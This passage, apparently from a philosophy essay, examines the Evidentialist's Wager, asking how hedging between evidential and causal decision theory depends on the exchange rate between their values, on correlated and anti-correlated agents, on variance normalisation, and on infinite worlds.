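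The best defence against the charge of unfairness is therefore the argument that the two theories should share a value function (V_EDT = V_CDT). Evil Twin adds very little to that argument. It shows that the scale doesn't guarantee EDT's dominance, but it gives no new reason to accept a shared value function to anyone who doubts it.

It also isn't clear that a scale can be unfair to a theory. *Statistical normalization methods* raises this doubt about its own principle of giving theories equal say. You can be unfair to a person, but if little is at stake according to a theory, you should presumably represent it that way. The paper's authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They think it matters more if there is no fact about how theories compare, or if you want to stop extreme theories from dominating your decisions. For example, someone with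 0.0001% credence that lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives shouldn't have to tell the truth when a lie would save billions.

Greaves and Ord contrast two ways in which an unlikely view can decide what you do. A minuscule credence that it's wonderful to set cats on fire shouldn't decide anything, but it makes sense to insure your house even if you are 99% sure you'll never make a claim. They think realistic cases in which the total view swamps its rivals are more like insurance, because an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the view and its advice in those cases isn't repugnant. EDT is also more like insurance, since plenty of informed people accept one-boxing and those who reject it think it's mistaken but not repugnant. So even if EDT decides what you do nearly every time, that alone doesn't show that something is wrong with the scale.

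### Agents who cancel you out

Since so much depends on beliefs about correlations, we need to consider correlations that work against EDT's usual advice. An evil twin does this by choosing as you do with opposite aims. An anti-correlated agent may share your aims, but tends to one-box when you two-box. In Moral Newcomb, if each correlation shifts the other agent's probability of one-boxing by one percentage point, the evidential advantage of one-boxing is

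8.8 + 0.088 × (correlated agents − anti-correlated agents).

Only the surplus of correlated over anti-correlated agents matters, so a tie requires 1,025 more correlated agents than anti-correlated ones. If anti-correlated agents outnumber correlated ones by more than 100, EDT also favours two-boxing.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that ordinary induction supports their assumption that correlated agents are the majority, unless you have some reason to think you are special. They add that an anti-correlated majority wouldn't be a counterexample to the wager, since even someone certain of EDT would then two-box. That's right, but CDT also recommends two-boxing, so there would be nothing to hedge. The problem case for the wager is a near-perfect balance between correlated and anti-correlated agents, where CDT would determine the decision. They consider this extremely unlikely.

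But an actual imbalance doesn't help if you can't tell which way it goes, because evidential expected value depends on your credences. Suppose you are sure that one group outnumbers the other by a billion, but think each is equally likely to be the larger. Then there is a 50% chance that the others add 88 million lives to the case for one-boxing and a 50% chance that they subtract 88 million. These cancel, leaving the original 8.8 lives, and someone with 1% credence in EDT should two-box. This worry is most serious for evil twins, because reasoning well may have little to do with having good aims.

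You might respond that a lot is still at stake on EDT in the choice of whether to try to find out which group is larger before touching the boxes. If the others kept mirroring you, knowing the answer would be worth about 44 million lives in expectation on EDT, because half the time you would otherwise one-box when you should two-box.

Your twins will look into it too. If 60% of them are good and 40% are evil, and everyone investigates competently, the good twins will learn that they are in the majority and the evil twins that they are in the minority. They will then have different evidence, so your choice will no longer be evidence of what the evil twins will do. The evil twins will one-box for their own ends, and you can't gain anything by two-boxing to influence them. The research therefore destroys the correlation on which the 44 million lives depended, at least if the twins start out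 as exact copies in everything but their aims. With looser correlations the effect is harder to predict, because many of the others may never investigate.

A simpler response is that your credences shouldn't be evenly balanced. You know of at least one agent who reasons as you do and shares your values, namely yourself. If you learned that a randomly chosen stranger had one-boxed, you would probably raise your estimate of how many others do, whereas you would lower it if you expected anti-correlation. The amount of anti-correlation possible is also limited. If Ann always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob always does the opposite of Cara, then Ann and Cara always do the same thing. As for evil twins, evolved creatures are more likely to prefer happiness to suffering than the reverse.

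None of these considerations is conclusive, but a very small shift in credence is enough to support the wager. In the example with a surplus of a billion, one-boxing becomes the better choice at 1% credence in EDT if your credence that the surplus is on your side rises from 50% to 50.0001%. If it falls to 49.9999% instead, EDT favours two-boxing, and the two theories agree.

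## Does the wager survive a different scale, or none?

Perhaps the argument for k = 1 doesn't convince you, and you think a life counts for k times as much on CDT as on EDT. With N weakly correlated agents, the stakes in Moral Newcomb are 8.8 + 0.088N lives on EDT and one life on CDT. At 1% credence in EDT, hedging favours one-boxing when

0.01 × (8.8 + 0.088N) > 0.99 × k,

which rearranges to

N > (99k − 8.8) / 0.088.

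| k | Correlated agents needed |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | None |
| 1 | 1,025 |
| 1,000 | About 1.1 million |
| 1 million | About 1.1 billion |
| 1 trillion | About 1.1 quadrillion |

For each extra unit of k, the wager needs another 1,125 correlated agents. That is few compared with the 10¹⁶ future lives that MacAskill and colleagues take from Bostrom. If all those people were correlated agents facing Moral Newcomb, one-boxing would win for any k below about 8.9 trillion. If only one in a million were, the limit would be about 8.9 million.

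A k that depends on N threatens the wager much more. Take the critic who wanted a pond rescue to matter equally on both theories, however many copies of you are beside ponds of their own. If jumping in raises each copy's probability of jumping by one percentage point, 1 + 0.01N lives are at stake on EDT and one on CDT, so the critic sets k to 1 + 0.01N. The stakes on EDT in Moral Newcomb are 8.8 × (1 + 0.01N), so after conversion they are always 8.8 times those on CDT. You should then one-box only if your credence in EDT is above about 10.2%, the same threshold as with no correlated agents.

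Even if k grows with N, it may grow too slowly to stop the wager. If k were the square root of N, for example, one-boxing would win once there were about 1.3 million agents. To stop the wager no matter how many agents there are, k has to stay above about 0.09 + N/1,125, so in the long run it must rise by at least one for every 1,125 agents.

### When k has no single value

If the theories are only roughly comparable, k might be anything from 1 to 1,000. For every acceptable k, you should then two-box if there are fewer than 1,025 correlated agents and one-box if there are more than about 1.1 million. Between those numbers, the answer depends on k.

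Jennifer Rose Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* suggests treating such cases as a set of ways to line up the two scales, then applying a rule for imprecise values. One such rule permits any act that does best on at least one member of the set, so in the middle range you may do either. A more cautious rule picks the act whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. Oddly, with 100,000 correlated agents, this rule's result depends on the constant m, which cancelled out before. If we count lives saved, the lowest values come from k = 1, so the rule favours one-boxing. If we count lives lost as negative numbers, the lowest values come from k = 1,000, so it favours two-boxing.

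You might instead think that k has one true value and be unsure what it is. You could then average over its possible values, but the result depends on which theory's unit you hold fixed. Suppose k is equally likely to be 1,000 or 1/1,000. If you hold EDT's unit fixed, a life on CDT is worth about 500 lives on EDT on average, and the wager needs about 562,000 agents. If you hold CDT's unit fixed, a life on EDT is worth about 500 lives on CDT on average, and you should one-box even with no correlated agents. A universal scale of choiceworthiness would determine which calculation to use, but without one the choice looks arbitrary.

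### Giving the theories an equal spread

Variance normalisation is a precise version of the principle of equal say. It rescales each theory's values so that their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is the same on every theory. The agent then maximises expected value as usual.

If there are only two acts, with values a and b, each value is |a − b|/2 from the mean, so the variance is (a − b)²/4. Giving EDT and CDT equal variance therefore makes the gap between the two acts the same size on both theories. In Moral Newcomb, this sets k to 8.8 + 0.088N, the number of lives at stake on EDT, and you should one-box only if P(EDT) > P(CDT). At 1% credence in EDT, you should two-box whether there are a thousand correlated agents or 10¹⁶.

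The rule has the same effect in High-Stakes Predictor I, where about 980,000 lives are at stake on EDT and a stick of gum is at stake on CDT. After normalisation the gum counts for as much as the lives, so under the rule someone with 51% credence in CDT should take the gum. No one who was persuaded to hedge by this case can accept that conclusion.

We could measure the spread over many decisions at once, so that k is the same in all of them. The stakes can then differ from one decision to the next, so the wager could work in some of them. In a simple model, every decision has two options, with values equally far above and below zero and one life apart on CDT. The options are usually one life apart on EDT too, but in a fraction s of decisions correlated agents stretch the gap to G lives. If G is large enough, those decisions account for nearly all the variance on EDT, and k is about √s × G.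 After rescaling, the stakes in a stretched decision are higher on EDT than on CDT by a factor of about 1/√s, however big G is. At 1% credence in EDT this factor has to exceed 99, so the wager works only if fewer than one decision in about 9,800 is stretched.

But if MacAskill and colleagues are right that there are nearly always a great many correlated agents, then stretched decisions are common, and the wager's own premise makes it fail on this scale.

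Another difficulty is which decisions to include. Gustafsson points out that if we include all possible options, the variance is undefined for theories that put no limit on how good or bad things can be, such as total utilitarianism. Defenders of the method avoid this by weighting options by a prior probability. Gustafsson replies that what you should do now can't plausibly depend on the priors you had in the past.

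MacAskill helped to develop variance normalisation but doesn't use it here. Riedener (2021) explains in *Uncertain Values* that MacAskill's thesis and his later book with Bykvist and Ord apply the method only to a restricted class of theories and allow other grounds for comparison for other theories. EDT and CDT have such grounds if they share a value function.

Riedener rejects the method as a general account because it ignores the content of the theories. For someone like Tarsney's Clara, more seems to be at stake if beauty matters as well as pleasure, but a rule that equalises the stakes can't allow this. Similarly, suppose an altruist is sure that lives matter but unsure whether the rescues correlated with hers give her a reason to act. The rule can't allow more to be at stake for her if they do.

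### Doing worse on both theories

My Favourite Theory, a policy Gustafsson once held, is to follow the theory you find most credible. It needs no scale for comparing theories, so if you favour CDT, you two-box in Moral Newcomb whatever the size of the universe.

Gustafsson's argument against this policy also works against variance normalisation over the available options, which gives the same advice when there are two theories and two acts. His example involves two moral theories, but EDT and CDT will do. You start with 50% credence in each, and you are about to read a paper that will raise your credence in one of them to 60%. You don't know which. Your decision will depend on the news:

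| | Better by, on EDT | Better by, on CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Paper favours EDT | One-boxing, 1 life | Two-boxing, 3 lives |
| Paper favours CDT | One-boxing, 3 lives | Two-boxing, 1 life |

The predictor has already made her guess in each case, so your plans can't affect it. Following your favourite theory means one-boxing if the paper favours EDT and two-boxing if it favours CDT. The opposite plan reverses these choices. If EDT is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will favour it, in which case following your favourite theory is better by one life. There is a 40% chance that the paper will favour CDT, in which case following your favourite theory is worse by three. The expected difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 lives. The calculation is the same if CDT is true. Following your favourite theory is therefore worse on both theories, and showing this doesn't require comparing a life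 on one theory with a life on the other.

You could avoid the problem by choosing a whole plan at the start and sticking to it. But then you would have to ignore what you learn from the paper, or let your choice depend on options you no longer have. Gustafsson argues that every policy without intertheoretic comparisons faces a problem like this. Maximising expected value with an exchange rate does not, even if you chose the rate arbitrarily, as long as you never change it. He concludes that this might be our best approach. (He leaves open another possibility, that it's irrational to be uncertain between such theories at all.)

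This helps the wager, because a large enough world can outweigh any fixed k. It also counts against the critic at the pond, whose k changes whenever she revises her estimate of the number of correlated agents, so Gustafsson's guarantee doesn't cover her.

My Favourite Theory also depends on how we count theories. Someone might have 40% credence in EDT and 20% in each of three versions of CDT that disagree only in unusual cases. EDT is then her favourite theory, so she one-boxes, although she is 60% sure that she should two-box. MacAskill raised this problem using versions of prioritarianism. Gustafsson answers that if the versions belong together, we can count them as one theory. If the objection is instead that you should do whatever is most likely to be right, that policy also fails in the sequential case.

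### Where else could k come from?

Riedener finds it hard to believe that there are no comparisons between theories. His example is someone with 99% credence that all animals' welfare matters and 1% that only human welfare does. She can spare a million non-human mammals a life of torture if one person suffers a hangnail. Clearly she should, although one of her theories implies otherwise. Riedener holds that comparisons between theories consist in facts like this. He also thinks it is ad hoc for sceptics about comparisons to fall back on My Favourite Theory, because being unable to compare the values is no reason to go by the probabilities alone.

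His book is about theories of value, but High-Stakes Predictor I can serve the same purpose for decision theories, because one undemanding judgement about the case is enough to put a ceiling on k. If you would one-box there with 1% credence in EDT, the gum's value on CDT must be less than that of about 9,900 lives on EDT. If a stick of gum is worth a millionth of a life, k is below 9.9 billion, and the wager in Moral Newcomb needs at most about 11 trillion correlated agents.

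Riedener appeals to norms for forming beliefs to explain why one value of k is correct. Other things equal, these norms favour simpler distributions of credence, smaller changes of mind and beliefs that support one another. He calls this view constructivism, because the norms determine how the theories compare rather than helping us discover it. The norm of simplicity favours k = 1. So does coherence, if you think that your only mistake if EDT were true would be overlooking correlations, which has nothing to do with how much a life is worth.

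The norm against large changes of mind is harder to apply. A causal decision theorist beside the pond thinks she has as much reason to jump in as one child's life can give her. If she has a million perfect copies and EDT is true, with k = 1 her reason is a million times stronger than she thought. With k = 1,000,000, her reason is as strong as she thought, but a child's life matters only a millionth as much as she thought. The second mistake seems worse, because Riedener thinks we shouldn't readily suppose that we have always misjudged everyday values. But his norms start from a person's existing beliefs, so the right k can vary from person to person. Someone who accepts CDT because she thinks we are specially responsible for what we cause may need a larger world before she one-boxes.

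Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes instead that we value an option under a moral theory by how much we desire it on the supposition that the theory is true. If we extend this to decision theories, the values under every theory come from one person's desires. The wager then depends on whether that person's desire to one-box, supposing EDT is true, keeps growing with the number of correlated agents. A perfect altruist's desire would keep growing, but someone who cares only slightly more about a million distant rescues than about a thousand could reasonably two-box in a world of any size. Makins would accept this result, since he wants to stop theories with enormous stakes from dictating what we do.

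Carr's own method doesn't compare theories. You divide your credence among hypotheses about how choiceworthy an act is, and you define the possible degrees in relation to one another, from "okay" to "downright monstrous". In Moral Newcomb, you might have 99% credence that two-boxing is better by one unit and 1% that one-boxing is better by x units. One-boxing wins if x is above 99. But you still need a reason to think that x is above 99 and not, say, 9, which is the same problem as choosing k. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, argues more generally that the problem of justifying value comparisons isn't specific to theories, so removing theories doesn't solve it.

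The "hard problem" in Carr's title concerns merely ordinal theories, which rank options without any information about how far apart they are. EDT and CDT both need that information to calculate expected values, so comparing them raises only what Carr calls the easy problem, matching the units. But some people may two-box simply because two-boxing is better whether box B is full or empty, and that reasoning ranks the acts without giving any stakes for k to multiply. Carr doubts that merely ordinal theories deserve any credence in ethics, because they can't represent bombing a school as a lot worse than giving a charity $4,999 instead of $5,000.

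### Infinite worlds

According to several leading cosmological theories, the universe is infinite. If every possible arrangement of matter also occurs infinitely often, infinitely many exact copies of you face the same boxes. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the value of k may then no longer matter.

"The Evidentialist's Wager" first has to explain why one-boxing is better on EDT. With infinitely many copies, the total number of people saved is the same infinite number whether each copy saves ten people or one. The paper uses a principle from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan called Catching Up, on which one world is better than another if it contains more value inside every sphere around you above a certain size. Frank Arntzenius's variant, Expected Catching Up, compares acts by the expected value inside these spheres.

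For a sphere with N correlated agents, the hedging calculation is the same as at the start of this section. As the sphere grows, the stakes on CDT stay at k while those on EDT grow without limit. If k is 1,000, hedging favors one-boxing in every sphere with more than about 1.1 million correlated agents. A larger k only requires a larger sphere. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that the wager then needs no contentious comparison, because it works for any finite k and m that relate the two theories' values. Nor does it require certainty that the universe is infinite, since even at one-in-a-million credence the expected number of correlated agents grows without limit.

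This argument applies to some people who think the theories are incomparable. Carr treats incomparability between merely ordinal theories as maximal indeterminacy. If we say the same about EDT and CDT, every positive k is acceptable. In a finite world, a small enough k favours one-boxing and a large enough k favours two-boxing, so the permissive rule allows either. In an infinite world, Expected Catching Up favours one-boxing for every finite k. But the argument doesn't apply to someone who denies that there is any k, even an indeterminate one. It also fails if k grows with the sphere, as it would if we equalised the theories' variance within each sphere.

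MacAskill and colleagues assume that correlated agents outnumber anti-correlated agents in every large enough sphere, but the argument needs a stronger assumption. Theirs could hold even if the surplus never rose above a thousand, which is too small to favor one-boxing at k = 1. The surplus has to keep growing with the size of the sphere, as it would if correlated agents were a steady majority.

Expected Catching Up also conflicts with Pareto, the principle that if two worlds contain the same people and everyone is at least as well off in the first, the first is at least as good. Pareto implies that moving people around doesn't make a world better or worse if nobody's welfare changes. Suppose that in every large sphere, correlated agents save two people for every one that anti-correlated agents save. Both groups of saved people are infinite, so we could rearrange them to reverse the ratio,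 just as we could list the whole numbers with two even ones for every odd one. Everyone is as well off as before, but Expected Catching Up now favours two-boxing.

Other approaches to infinite value also support the wager. Bostrom's approach uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that we can multiply by probabilities. Theories that discount value by distance also support the wager if the discount isn't too steep, but the stakes on EDT may then be finite. If so, a large enough k could outweigh them.

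Amanda Askell has shown that if you accept Pareto and some other very plausible assumptions, you must accept that many infinite worlds are incomparable. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that, in the infinite case, if you want to avoid widespread incomparability, you will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

If you accept the incomparability instead, choosing a scale may not help. EDT might not rank one-boxing above two-boxing, because some distant people would do better and others worse. On CDT your choice makes no difference to distant people, and two-boxing saves one more person nearby, which is an improvement by Pareto alone. CDT would then favour two-boxing and EDT would favour neither act, whatever the value of k.
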